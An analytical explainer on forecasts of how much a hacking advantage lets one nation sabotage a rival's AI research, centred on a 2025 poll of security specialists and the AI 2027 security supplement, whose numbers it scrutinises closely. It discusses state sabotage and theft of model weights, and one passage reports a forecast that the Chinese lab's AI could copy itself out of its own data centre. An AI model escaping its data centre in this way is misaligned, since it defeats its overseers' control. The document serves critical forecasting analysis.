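# Expert estimates of how far an advantage in cyberattack could slow a rival's AI research

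## What is being estimated, and why

Two countries racing to build advanced AI can each try to delay the other as well as speed up their own work. One way to do this is to break into the rival's computers and damage its research. AI systems are becoming capable hackers, so the country with the better AI may also be better able to delay the other. A few forecasters and security specialists have tried to estimate how much better at hacking the attacker's AI would have to be, and how long the attacks would delay the victim.

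The most direct estimate comes from one question in a January 2025 poll of about ten security specialists. Their pooled answer was that the attacker's AI would need to handle hacking tasks roughly 23 times as long as those the rival's AI could handle. That answer went into the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of a race between the United States and China.

### Why slow a rival down

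In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, explained the motive by analogy with nuclear weapons. A state without the bomb that hears its enemy will have one next year can give in or try something desperate against the enemy's programme, while a state that already has the bomb has a reason to act before its enemy catches up. Alexander thinks that superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) would likewise bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could significantly resist. He suggests that if America were on course to get there three months before China, China might consider striking American data centres.

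People disagree about whether a few months could matter that much. But a government that strongly suspected they could would think three months worth trying to gain, and hacking is a less conspicuous way to gain them than a missile strike.

In *Security Forecast*, the security supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) gives a reason to slow a rival's AI research that applies well before superintelligence. Once AI speeds up AI research, a lead can compound, because the side with better AI improves it faster. Companies have a similar commercial motive, but attacking a competitor is a crime in most countries, and Dean's estimates concern companies with a government behind them.

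### Sabotage and theft

Hackers can also steal, and most discussion of security at AI companies is about theft. A thief might want the model weights (the very large file of numbers that makes up a trained AI system) or the algorithmic secrets (the research insights used to build it). Theft speeds up the thief's research and shrinks the victim's lead, but the victim keeps its model and its research continues as before. Sabotage slows the victim's research without speeding up the attacker's. A saboteur might corrupt a rival's training data or plant a bug that spoils experiments for weeks before anyone finds it.

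If one country is six months ahead and its rival steals its newest model, the gap may close almost at once. If the leader then cuts the rival's research speed by a third for three months, the gap reopens by about one month, but the leader doesn't reach its own goal any sooner.

The country that is behind has a lot to gain from theft, while the leader would mostly find things it already knows. Dean likewise assumes that until early 2027 his Chinese company is too far behind to produce many advances that would help the Americans. For a leader, the main offensive use of better hacking is therefore sabotage, and the 2025 poll question centres on that case. Theft still matters to the answer because whoever steals a model also gains its hacking skill.

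### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In 2026 China, short of computing power, directs its new AI chips to a single data centre with about 10% of the world's AI-relevant computing. In 2027 OpenBrain automates programming and its research accelerates sharply, while China falls behind in software and steals OpenBrain's model. In one ending OpenBrain then races on, and in the other it slows down. Several supplements explain the numbers, and Romeo Dean's supplement on security follows the racing branch to December 2027. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another co-author, said that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story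 can be, and that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication the team's expectations had moved later, and Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, presented the scenario as nearer to an 80th-percentile fast case than to the team's median.

### The units

Dean measures an AI's hacking ability by its **hacking horizon**, the length of hacking task it completes half the time. A task's length is the time a top professional team of five would need to do it, and the AI must do it at no greater cost than the team would. For example, an AI with a five-hour horizon succeeds at half of the hacking tasks that would take the team five hours.

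The poll's unit, **first solve time**, came from hacking competitions, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A problem's first solve time is how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The longest is 25 hours in Cybench, a set of 40 such problems that researchers use to test AI systems.

Competition problems are easier than real break-ins because they are well specified and contestants know that a solution exists. Dean guesses that a team attacking a real target would typically have to try about five equally long approaches before one worked. He therefore counts a perfect score on 25-hour competition problems as a hacking horizon of five hours. The factor of five is rough, but it cancels out in any comparison between two AIs if it applies equally to both.

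The unit of research speed is the **progress multiplier**, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 5, a company does in one month what its human researchers alone would do in five. Dean puts OpenBrain's multiplier at 2 in December 2026 and at 1,000 a year later.

**Slowdown** is the percentage by which sabotage reduces a rival's research speed, compared with what the speed would have been. A company that works at a multiplier of 9 because of attacks, when it would otherwise have worked at 10, suffers a slowdown of 10%. Dean defines it less clearly, as preventing a percentage of the multiplier "from increasing from one period to the next", but his example shows that he means the same thing. In August 2027 OpenBrain works at 25 when it would otherwise have worked at 27.78, a loss of 10%. However, his table gives 3% for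 Chinese sabotage of OpenBrain in that month and 10% for American sabotage of DeepCent, so he seems to have used the wrong entry in the example.

### A ratio is not a number of months

People state a lead in AI in two ways. The **lead ratio** is the attacker's hacking horizon divided by the rival's: 5 hours against 2 hours is a ratio of 2.5. The **time lead** is how many months earlier one side reaches a given capability than the other. The link between them is the speed at which horizons grow. If the leader's horizon doubles at a steady rate, then

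time lead = doubling time × log₂(lead ratio).

A fourfold ratio is a lead of a year if the doubling time is six months, but only two months if the doubling time is one month.

Dean's forecast shows how far the two measures can diverge. The horizons below are his. The last column is calculated from them, assuming steady exponential growth between his dates, and shows how much earlier OpenBrain had the horizon that DeepCent has on each date.

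| Date | OpenBrain's horizon | DeepCent's horizon | Lead ratio | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 50 minutes | 12 minutes | 4.2 | about 10.5 months |
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 2 hours | 2.5 | about 6 months |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 10 hours | 2.4 | about 2 months |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 100 hours | 4 | about 2 months |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 50 | about 2.5 months |

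A ratio of about 4 corresponds to a time lead of more than ten months in December 2025 but only two months in August 2027. In the last four months, the ratio grows more than twelvefold while the time lead hardly changes. China steals the American model between the dates in the second and third rows. The time lead drops by almost two thirds over that period, but the ratio barely moves, so the ratio alone would not reveal the theft.

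Comparisons of American and Chinese AI often give the gap in months, but the poll's answer is a ratio. Converting "about seven months behind" to a ratio requires a doubling time for hacking ability and the assumption that the gap in hacking is the same as the gap in AI generally.

Three questions need to be kept separate. The first is how big a lead the attacker needs. The answer is a lead ratio, and it makes sense only for a stated amount of damage. The second is how much delay a given lead can cause, which depends on the size of the slowdown and how long it lasts. A slowdown of one third for three months leaves the victim one month behind where it would have been. The third is when the delay decides the race. A lost month hardly matters if both sides are years from the goal, but it might be decisive if they are weeks apart near the finish. The poll asked for the lead ratio needed to gain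 one extra month of lead within three months. It didn't ask whether one month would be enough to win.

### How the scenario's pace compares with events

Dean's dates depend on the scenario's timetable, which its authors have graded more than once. For each numerical prediction, they estimate the pace of progress, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the aggregate pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly above the forecast, at about $20 billion against $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, was 74.5%, well short of the 85% the scenario predicted by mid-2025.

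In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90%. The AI Futures Project also judged that the scenario's six-month gap between the two countries was about right, since a general index of AI capability showed a gap of about seven months. It saw no sign that China had merged its AI companies into one national effort, as happens in the scenario by mid-2026. This difference matters for sabotage because Dean has DeepCent spend 2027 inside a single isolated and heavily guarded site, and a Chinese industry still spread over several companies would be a different target.

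In the latest update, from 10 November 2026, all the forecasters expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance of that happening before 2029. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, had just reported on 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated that AI was speeding up overall AI progress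 by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This factor is not directly comparable with the multiplier of 2 in Dean's forecast for December 2026, which applies to research.

"Five months ahead" describes one measure at one company, not the whole scenario. Outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the picture more broadly. He cites OpenAI's data on real research work inside the company, which show that the length of task its AI completes 80% of the time grew far more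 slowly between June and October than the scenario projected. METR and Naam could both be right, because METR's figure comes from well-specified tests and Naam's from messy work. Sabotaging a guarded research programme looks more like the messy work.

The dispute affects some estimates more than others. Dean extended his hacking horizons beyond the range of Cybench by assuming that they rise with the progress multiplier, so a faster or slower pace moves every later date in his table. The pace does not by itself change the ratio an attacker would need, but the faster horizons double, the fewer months any given ratio represents.

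## The 2025 poll of security specialists

On 23 January 2025, FAR.Labs, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, California, hosted a forecasting session on AI security over Zoom. About ten security specialists took part. The ratio of 23 comes from one question in that session. Dean reports the result in an appendix to his security supplement and cites it as unpublished data, with ten participants and a response rate of 90%.

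The participants imagined a cyberwar in which the United States and China each tried to sabotage the other's AI development, and China's AI had a first solve time of one day. They estimated the first solve time that the American AI would need for the United States to add at least one month to its lead within three months through sabotage. The pooled answer was 23.2 days.

A ratio of 23.2 is about 4.5 doublings. An attacker with that advantage had its rival's present ability 18 months ago if hacking horizons double every four months, or four and a half months ago if they double every month. Either way, the specialists were describing a country that already has a comfortable lead in hacking and uses sabotage to gain one more month. Dean does not report how much better China's AI would have to be to slow American research.

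### How one month becomes 33%

The question is worded in months and gives no percentage. Dean describes it as asking what advantage an attacker needs to cause a slowdown of roughly 33%. He doesn't show the calculation, but he presumably assumes that both countries' research advances at a steady pace and that sabotage leaves China with only two months' work done in three months. China then loses a third of its progress, and the American lead grows by one month.

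If both sides lose some speed, the sum becomes

added lead = 3 months × (victim's slowdown − attacker's slowdown).

The 33% figure assumes that the attacker's own research doesn't slow at all, which is an odd assumption for a question about a cyberwar in which both sides attack. If Chinese attacks slow American research by 5%, the Americans have to slow Chinese research by 38% to end up a month ahead.

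The damage also has to begin on the first day. Breaking in takes time, and a bug that an attacker plants in the second week may not spoil any results until the sixth. If the attackers spend the first month getting in, they have to halve China's research speed for the remaining two months. If getting in takes two months, they have to stop the research completely in the third.

### Months when research is accelerating

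A "month of lead" is simple when research moves at a steady pace. In the race that Dean forecasts, research speeds up enormously, and how much the victim must be slowed to lose a month depends on what causes the speedup.

If China's research speed depends only on how good its own AI already is, then sabotage that cuts this speed by a third for three months leaves China with the progress it would otherwise have made in two. It ends up exactly one month behind, however sharply its research is accelerating.

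Now suppose that China's research speeds up for reasons that sabotage doesn't affect, such as a steady supply of new chips or of ideas published abroad. The third month would then have been the most productive of the three. To leave China one month behind at the end, the attacker has to destroy as much work as China would have done in that third month, which is more than a third of the total.

In Dean's figures, the progress multiplier for DeepCent, the Chinese company in the scenario, rises from 4 to 10 between April and August 2027, doubling about every three months. It then rises from 10 to 200 between August and December, doubling about every month. The table shows the results of applying these two rates alongside the simpler cases.

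| Assumption | Slowdown that costs the victim one month in three |
|---|---|
| Steady pace, attacker unharmed, damage from the first day | 33% |
| The same, but the attacker loses 5% of its own speed | 38% |
| The same as the first row, but damage starts after one month | 50% |
| Accelerating, and speed depends only on the victim's own progress | 33% |
| Speed doubles every three months for outside reasons | 41% |
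| Speed doubles every month for outside reasons | 57% |

The scenario is about AI speeding up the research that produces better AI, so the slow-clock case is probably closer to what Dean has in mind. In that case, 33% is about right, though the true requirement would be somewhat higher because chips and borrowed ideas also matter. The participants may not have considered acceleration at all.

The participants probably meant a loss of one calendar month, because the question mentions that month alongside a three-month period. If the loss were instead one month of unaided human work, the task would be almost trivial. At a progress multiplier of 10, a company does 30 such months of work in three calendar months, so a slowdown of only about 3% would eliminate one of them. Readers can easily confuse the two kinds of month when they move between the poll and the multiplier.

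### One number from about ten people

It is unclear whether nine or ten people answered in January. For an earlier session, in November 2024, Dean reports 30 participants and the same 90% response rate, and his tables show 27 answers. Counted the same way, the January figure rests on nine people. But his footnotes attribute other January results to "10 participants", and the arithmetic favours ten. One of those results is an average probability of 41.5%, which ten people answering in whole percentages could produce but nine could not, even with rounding, if it is a plain average.

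If the pollsters used plain averages throughout, their figure for the sabotage question may be misleading. A plain average works tolerably well for probabilities, which can't go above 100%, but badly for a quantity that one person might put at 3 and another at 300. Nine people who answered 3 days and one who answered 205 would average 23.2, although almost everyone in the group thought a threefold advantage was enough. A geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is less sensitive to a single huge answer. But five people who said 5.4 and five who said 100 would also have a geometric mean of 23.2, although nobody's answer was near that figure. Dean publishes neither the individual answers nor the rule for combining them, so either pattern is possible.

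He reads the result as "roughly 10-50x". That range looks like a rounding of the pooled answer, since each end is a little more than a factor of two away from 23.2, and it may not describe the lowest and highest answers. If ten people answered and the figure is a geometric mean, 10 to 50 would be about the right 95% interval provided that around two thirds of the answers fell between 8 and 70. That would be fairly close agreement on such a speculative question. If the answers were more spread out, the margin of error would be wider. If the figure is a plain average and one answer was extreme, the margin would mean very little. In any case, it would not account for the possibility that the whole group was wrong in the same direction.

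Two features of the question make the answers harder to pool. First, it asks for the number of days at which a statement becomes true, without saying how likely success has to be. One participant might give the advantage at which the United States would have an even chance of gaining the month, and another the advantage at which it could count on gaining it. Second, a specialist who thinks no hacking advantage would achieve this against a well-isolated target has no number to write down. If such a person was present and left the question blank, the average excludes the most sceptical view.

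Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the supplements, which include the security forecast, turn *AI 2027* "from cool story to research-backed debate contribution". The only research Dean cites on sabotage is this one answer.

### Who the specialists were

Dean describes the people he polled as security professionals at AI security workshops, and he keeps them anonymous. He says nothing more about the January group.

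More is known about the November event. AI Security Forum's *AI Security and Global Catastrophic Risk Workshop* advertised a one-day meeting at FAR.Labs on 16 November 2024, the date and place that Dean gives for the earlier poll. The organisers wanted 20 to 40 people with strong backgrounds in information security, especially in hardware or fields such as defence, finance and critical infrastructure. Applicants didn't need to know anything about AI. The day was meant to introduce them to arguments that AI could cause a global catastrophe and put them in touch with organisations working on the problem.

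If the January group came from the same circles, its members knew how professionals break into systems and keep others out. Answering the sabotage question also requires estimating how often an AI with a given horizon would get into the rival's network, how much research a successful intruder could ruin, and how quickly the researchers would notice and recover. The last two estimates depend on how AI companies run their experiments, which an expert in securing banks may know little about.

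The respondents chose to spend a Saturday on catastrophic risks from AI, so they are not a random sample of security experts. This could bias their estimates in either direction. Someone who expects AI hackers to be devastating might think a small advantage is enough, while someone who has spent a career defending military networks might think a very large one is necessary.

### A unit beyond any contest

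First solve time is a sensible measure of difficulty for the competition problems it comes from. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) used it because it is based on real results. Teams compete for prizes and prestige, so the fastest team's time is a fair sign of how hard a problem is. It was also a good guide to what AI could do in the paper's tests. Without hints, the models between them solved 73% of the problems with a first solve time of up to 11 minutes, and none with a longer one.

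The times are less precise than they look, however. For the largest contest, Zhang and colleagues took eight teams that had solved every problem and measured the time from the start of the contest to each team's solution, which includes any time the team spent on other problems first. In another case, teams first solved a problem 4 hours and 52 minutes into the contest. The researchers recorded 52 minutes because the organisers had released a second wave of problems at the four-hour mark and had labelled this one easy.

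Errors of that size hardly matter next to a factor of 23. A bigger difficulty is that the contest problems cover almost none of the range in question. Only one of the 40 problems, a cryptography puzzle, took the fastest team about a day, and the next hardest took 7 hours and 34 minutes. The contests last only several days, so they can't produce a first solve time of 23 days. They also differ from real break-ins in ways that ought to matter more as tasks get longer. A typical problem consists of a few files with tens or hundreds of lines of code, whereas a real system can have hundreds of thousands of files.

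The participants were comparing two AIs that nobody had seen. In the best result that Zhang and colleagues cite from late 2024, from the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, an AI solved a problem that had taken the first human team 75 minutes. China's AI in the question can solve problems that take about 20 times as long, and the American AI can solve problems that take about 450 times as long.

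Dean says that the poll defined its unit in the same way as his hacking horizon. That gives the figure of 23 days a meaning, but the participants had no examples of such long tasks to go by. They would also have had to assume that the difficulty of a task for AI rises regularly with the time it takes people. That was true in the 2024 tests but isn't always. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, cautions that Cybench's difficulty ratings, which are based on human speed, "do not always reflect AI model performance".

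People have trouble turning impressions of Cybench into numerical forecasts, even over short periods. In a separate survey, forecasters underestimated how far scores on the benchmark would rise during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed the reasons a few dozen of them gave. Some said the problems were very hard but didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and the author couldn't see how they got from there to a figure. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because these would draw attention to their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

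### A rival at one day, behind unknown defences

The question sets the time horizon of China's AI at one day. The supplement treats the answer as a ratio that applies at any level, and Dean uses it for December 2027, when he gives DeepCent a horizon of 4,000 hours. First solve times measure elapsed time, so a day should be 24 hours, which makes DeepCent's horizon about 170 times as long as the one in the question. But when Dean converts another of the session's answers, he equates a year with roughly 3,000 hours, or about eight hours a day. By that count, DeepCent's horizon is about 500 times as long.

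The required ratio can't be the same at every level of capability. An AI that can manage 23-minute tasks has the required advantage over one that can manage one-minute tasks, but it could hardly disrupt a national research programme. At the other extreme, Dean tentatively expects that during 2028 both countries will approach a point where the defender has the upper hand. If AI eventually finds and repairs nearly every flaw in important software, an attacker with 23 times the rival's horizon may have very little left to exploit.

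In between, the ratio makes most sense if each side relies on its own AI for defence. China's AI fixes the flaws it can find, and the Americans use the ones it can't. But much of a target's protection doesn't depend on its AI. A data centre with no connection to the outside world is hard to enter whether its owner's AI has a horizon of an hour or a month, so success there depends on the attacker's absolute ability.

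The question doesn't specify how well China protects its research, which is therefore a serious omission. The usual scale for such protection comes from RAND, an American research organisation, and runs from SL1 to SL5 according to the attackers a company could withstand. A company at SL3 could hold off a criminal group of about ten professionals with up to $1 million, while one at SL5 could hold off a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with around 1,000 people, up to $1 billion and several years to prepare. Other questions in the January session specify a data centre at SL4, but the sabotage question gives no level. Two participants could have agreed completely about hacking and still given answers that differed by a factor of 100 if one pictured an ordinary technology company and the other an isolated, closely guarded site.

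The question also leaves resources unspecified, including how many copies of its AI each country can run, how many human hackers work alongside them, and whether American intelligence is already inside Chinese networks when the three months begin.

### How exposed the specialists thought AI companies were

Several other questions were about the security of AI companies. In November, participants said whether they agreed with three statements, and each statement received 27 answers.

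| Statement (paraphrased) | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal a leading model's weights from an American company before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| No AI company will reach SL5 for its weights without legal pressure and government help | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| If the government made AI security its top defence priority, with over $100 billion, a whole AI project could reach SL5 in under six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

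Twenty-one people, or 78% of those who answered, agreed with the first statement and so thought theft likely. That figure is not an estimate of the chance of theft. The result on the third statement is weaker, with a little over half of the group doubting that even an enormous effort could finish within six months.

In their January answers, participants gave, on average, a 41.5% chance that Stargate, a giant American data-centre project, or a cluster of similar size would meet the SL5 standard before 2028. They gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole a leading American model in 2027. They gave a 32.8% chance that the government would step in urgently and raise security to SL5 within six months if it learned that China had stolen an AI with a perfect score on Cybench.

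So the specialists expected leading American companies to remain vulnerable to state hackers for years. Most of the November group expected ordinary state hackers to succeed at theft, yet specialists from the same workshops thought a saboteur would need an AI 23 times as good as its target's. The different targets may partly explain this, since the theft questions concern American companies and the sabotage question concerns a Chinese programme. The tasks also differ, because a thief has to succeed only once, whereas a saboteur has to prevent a third of the rival's research for three months while the rival looks for the cause.

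The security levels are also an imperfect guide to protection against sabotage because RAND designed them around theft. According to Dean, the main difficulty in reaching SL3 is restricting the fast connections out of a data centre. Restricting them makes it harder to steal the weights but does much less to keep out a few altered lines of code.

In one January question, which applies to both kinds of attack, participants estimated the chance that a government project with 200 top AI researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government had chosen its staff to avoid this. They put it at 51% for an American project and 31.7% for a Chinese one. An insider can carry malicious code past an air gap by hand, so an attacker with one might do serious damage with a much smaller hacking lead than 23 to 1.

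## How AI 2027 turns a hacking lead into a slowdown

Dean gets from test scores to research delays in four steps. He extrapolates each company's score on Cybench, converts the score to a hacking horizon, extends the horizon beyond what the benchmark can measure, and then judges, without a formula, how much each side could slow the other. He estimates that American sabotage slows DeepCent's research by 40% in December 2027, while Chinese sabotage never slows OpenBrain's by more than 5%.

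The 40% depends mainly on how fast research accelerates in late 2027. OpenBrain is only two or three months ahead by then, but AI is improving so quickly that those months amount to a fiftyfold lead in hacking.

### From test scores to a hacking horizon

Dean estimates that OpenBrain could solve 40% of Cybench in December 2024 and DeepCent 35%. Published scores from that year were much lower. The best model that Zhang and colleagues tested solved 17.5% of the problems in one attempt and at most 20% in three. Dean's figures are higher partly because he allows up to ten submissions, with the AI told after each one whether it was right. He also estimates what the best AI inside a company could do, which he expects to be ahead of anything the public has seen.

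Dean extrapolates with a logistic curve, which climbs steeply in the middle and flattens as it nears 100%. On this curve, the ratio of problems solved to problems failed grows by the same factor every year. OpenBrain's score rises from 40% to 80% during 2025, which raises the ratio sixfold, from 2:3 to 4:1. Another sixfold rise in 2026 would bring it to 24:1, or a score of 96%, which is close to Dean's figure of 100% for that December.

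DeepCent's scores don't fit a curve of this kind. They rise from 35% to 50% during 2025, and the same growth would take them to 65% a year later, but Dean puts them at 90%. He doesn't explain the jump, though he may have been thinking of China's merger of its AI companies in mid-2026. On his scale, a score of 65% would correspond to a horizon of roughly 25 minutes, and OpenBrain's lead in December 2026 would be about 12 to 1 instead of 2.5 to 1.

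Real models have improved on Cybench faster than OpenBrain does in the forecast. *Section 3*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives perfect single-attempt scores for that model and Claude Opus 4.6 on the 35 Cybench problems that Anthropic could run. The card dates from April 2026, when Dean's curve puts OpenBrain at about 88%.

To turn a score into a horizon, Dean assumes that an AI that can solve all competition problems of a given length would manage only half of hacking tasks in general. He then divides by five to allow for a real attacker's failed approaches, so a perfect score becomes a horizon of five hours.

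The division by five is debatable. A hacking horizon already includes the time the human team would spend on failed approaches, so the correction may penalise the AI twice for the same difficulty. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a competition problem typically tests a single skill, while a real attack can require chaining several flaws together, and Dean makes no separate allowance for that.

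The five-hour figure also depends on a single problem, the 25-hour cryptography puzzle. Without it, a perfect score would have meant a horizon of an hour and a half. Yet Dean gives DeepCent a two-hour horizon for a score of 90%, when it still fails four problems. He must have used another rule for scores below 100%, which he doesn't describe.

### Beyond the benchmark

For 2027, when scores can't rise any further, Dean ties the horizon to the progress multiplier. He gives no formula, but from December 2026 onwards OpenBrain's figures closely follow a simple one:

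hacking horizon ∝ (progress multiplier)^1.7.

Each time research speed doubles, the horizon slightly more than triples. Between August and December 2027, the multiplier rises from 25 to 1,000, and the horizon rises from 400 hours to 200,000. A team of five working 40-hour weeks would need almost a century for a task of that length, and it is hard to say what such a task would be.

Some evidence ties hacking ability to general ability. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic didn't train that model on security tasks, and its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. But Dean also needs the exchange rate between research speed and hacking ability to stay the same at levels far beyond any existing AI.

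The main source for the multipliers themselves is another supplement to the scenario. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, assign a multiplier to each of several milestones:

- 5 for an AI that matches the best programmers and is much faster and cheaper
- 25 for one that does the same for all AI research
- 250 for one vastly better than the best human researchers
- 2,000 for superintelligence

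The figure of 25 comes mostly from surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. In December 2025 the AI 2027 team added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and it has since published a new model.

If the first milestone arrives in March 2027, the 80% interval that Dean's colleagues give for the third runs from May 2027 to 2034. Their median date for superintelligence is April 2028, four months after the scenario reaches it. Dean's December figures therefore describe a scenario that moves faster than his colleagues' central estimate.

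*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the forecast, shows how much the forecast depends on the multipliers. By the supplement's median estimates, human researchers without AI assistance or more computing power would need well over a century to reach superintelligence. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, states that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how fast the whole can go. If waiting for experiments to finish holds research back more than Kokotajlo and Lifland expect, the multipliers will be smaller, and by Dean's method the hacking horizons will be shorter too.

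### The judged slowdown

The horizons and slowdowns below are Dean's, and the lead ratios follow from his horizons.

| Date | OpenBrain's horizon | DeepCent's horizon | Lead ratio | Slowdown of DeepCent | Slowdown of OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 1.7 | under 1% | under 1% |
| December 2025 | 50 minutes | 12 minutes | 4.2 | under 1% | under 1% |
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 2 hours | 2.5 | 2% | 1% |
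| April 2027 | 24 hours | 10 hours | 2.4 | 3% | 2% |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 100 hours | 4 | 10% | 3% |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 50 | 40% | 5% |

Dean describes what drives the last two columns. Sabotage in 2026 is limited to minor attempts to corrupt training data. After China steals OpenBrain's model in early 2027, both sides attack harder. They work covertly at first, because a hidden bug can disrupt research for weeks or months, but later they care less about being caught. Meanwhile, each side's AI keeps repairing flaws and inventing defences. Dean doesn't show how this leads to 10% in August or 40% in December.

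The slowdown can't depend only on the lead ratio. In December 2025 OpenBrain leads by 4.2 to 1 and the slowdown is under 1%, while in August 2027 it leads by 4 to 1 and the slowdown is 10%. Greater effort by the attackers or the much longer horizons on both sides could explain the difference.

The figures for Chinese sabotage are odder. During 2027 DeepCent's disadvantage in hacking grows from 2.5-fold to 50-fold, yet the damage it does rises from 1% to 5%. Dean explains why Chinese attacks stay weak, but not why they get stronger. He may think that China tries harder, or that damage depends partly on absolute hacking ability and not only on the ratio between the two sides. If absolute ability does matter, a ratio taken from the poll isn't enough to determine the American figure.

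The early figures, a slowdown of 2 or 3%, are consistent with the story in *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in February 2027 in retaliation for the theft, but they do no serious immediate damage.

The December figure of 40% is harder to accept. The slowdown has quadrupled even though DeepCent's protection against theft of its weights has by then reached SL5, the highest level. Dean did allow for this security when he estimated the chance that DeepCent's AI would escape. The January poll also asked how good an AI would have to be at hacking to copy itself out of its own data centre, and DeepCent's AI reaches that level in December. Dean writes that, taken at face value, this would mean a 50% chance of escape, but he lowers it to 10% because of the SL5 security. He mentions no such reduction for sabotage. The same fivefold cut would lower the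 40% slowdown to 8%, though the cases differ because the escape question specified an SL4 data centre and the sabotage question specified no security level.

### How well the forecast matches the poll

The poll's estimate of the ratio needed for a slowdown of about 33% was 23.2. Dean's table has no entry at that ratio, but interpolating between his last two dates gives a slowdown of 31% if each doubling of the ratio adds the same number of points (about 8), or only 23% if the slowdown rises linearly with the ratio.

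Dean cites the poll in support of this forecast and notes that OpenBrain achieves the required advantage by December 2027. The match between the 31% and the poll therefore shows that he followed the poll, at least roughly, and isn't independent confirmation.

He also followed it to a very different level of ability. The specialists were asked about a Chinese AI that can handle one-day tasks. In the forecast, DeepCent's horizon passes 24 hours around May 2027, assuming steady growth between April and August. OpenBrain's is then about 70 hours, a ratio of 2.9. If the specialists took a day to mean eight working hours, DeepCent reaches that level in about March, when the ratio is 2.4. At the level they considered, the American lead is around a tenth of what they thought necessary.

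The ratio of OpenBrain's horizon to DeepCent's doesn't reach 23 until about November. By then OpenBrain's horizon is around 30,000 hours. DeepCent's is around 1,300 hours, more than 50 times the horizon in the question.

OpenBrain crosses the threshold almost entirely because its horizon grows 500-fold between August and December, doubling roughly every two weeks. At that rate, a two-month lead gives a ratio of about 22, compared with only 1.4 if the horizon doubled every four months.

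*AI 2027* says that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and that AI could plausibly go through the advances of 2027 about five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, OpenBrain's horizon would double about every ten weeks even in the final stretch, and a two-month lead would give a ratio of less than 2. But a slower race might also leave DeepCent more months behind, which would raise the ratio again.

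### How firm is the fiftyfold lead?

Even if one accepts the acceleration, other figures in Dean's own forecast point to a ratio well below 50 in December 2027.

In one set of figures, Dean converts each AI's ability into a number of human hackers. He multiplies the horizon by five, because the team has five people, and divides by the time available. OpenBrain's 400 hours in August become 2,000 hours of individual work, or 250 people working an eight-hour day. For December, he equates DeepCent's AI with 5,000 people working for a day, or 200 people working for 200 hours. Both imply a horizon of 8,000 hours, but his table lists 4,000. At 8,000 hours, the American lead would be 25 to 1. Either number could be the mistake, but Dean says elsewhere that DeepCent reaches 3,000 hours around December, which is closer to 4,000.

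A bigger doubt is that Dean's figures link research speed to hacking ability differently for the two companies. DeepCent's research multiplier in December is 200. Based on OpenBrain's figures, an AI with that multiplier should have a hacking horizon of about 13,000 hours, more than three times what Dean gives DeepCent. Using the same conversion for both companies gives a lead ratio of 15. A ratio of 23 would require OpenBrain to do research about six and a half times as fast as DeepCent, but in the forecast it is five times as fast. Dean may have had reasons to think that DeepCent's AI would be worse at hacking than at research, but he doesn't mention any.

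This method is also partly circular. DeepCent's multiplier of 200 is what remains after American sabotage has removed 40% of its speed. Without the sabotage it would be 333. A bug that ruins experiments slows research, but it doesn't immediately make the Chinese AI a worse hacker. If hacking ability is inferred from the reduced multiplier, the sabotage widens the hacking lead that is supposed to make it possible. Using the multipliers that each company would have without sabotage, the lead ratio falls to 7. That is too low, because earlier sabotage would have left DeepCent with weaker AI by December. On this method, the right figure is somewhere between 7 and 15.

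| Basis for the lead ratio in December 2027 | Lead ratio | Slowdown of DeepCent at that ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's stated horizons | 50 | 40% |
| His equivalent numbers of human hackers for DeepCent | 25 | 32% |
| OpenBrain's conversion from research speed, used for both companies | 15 | 26% |
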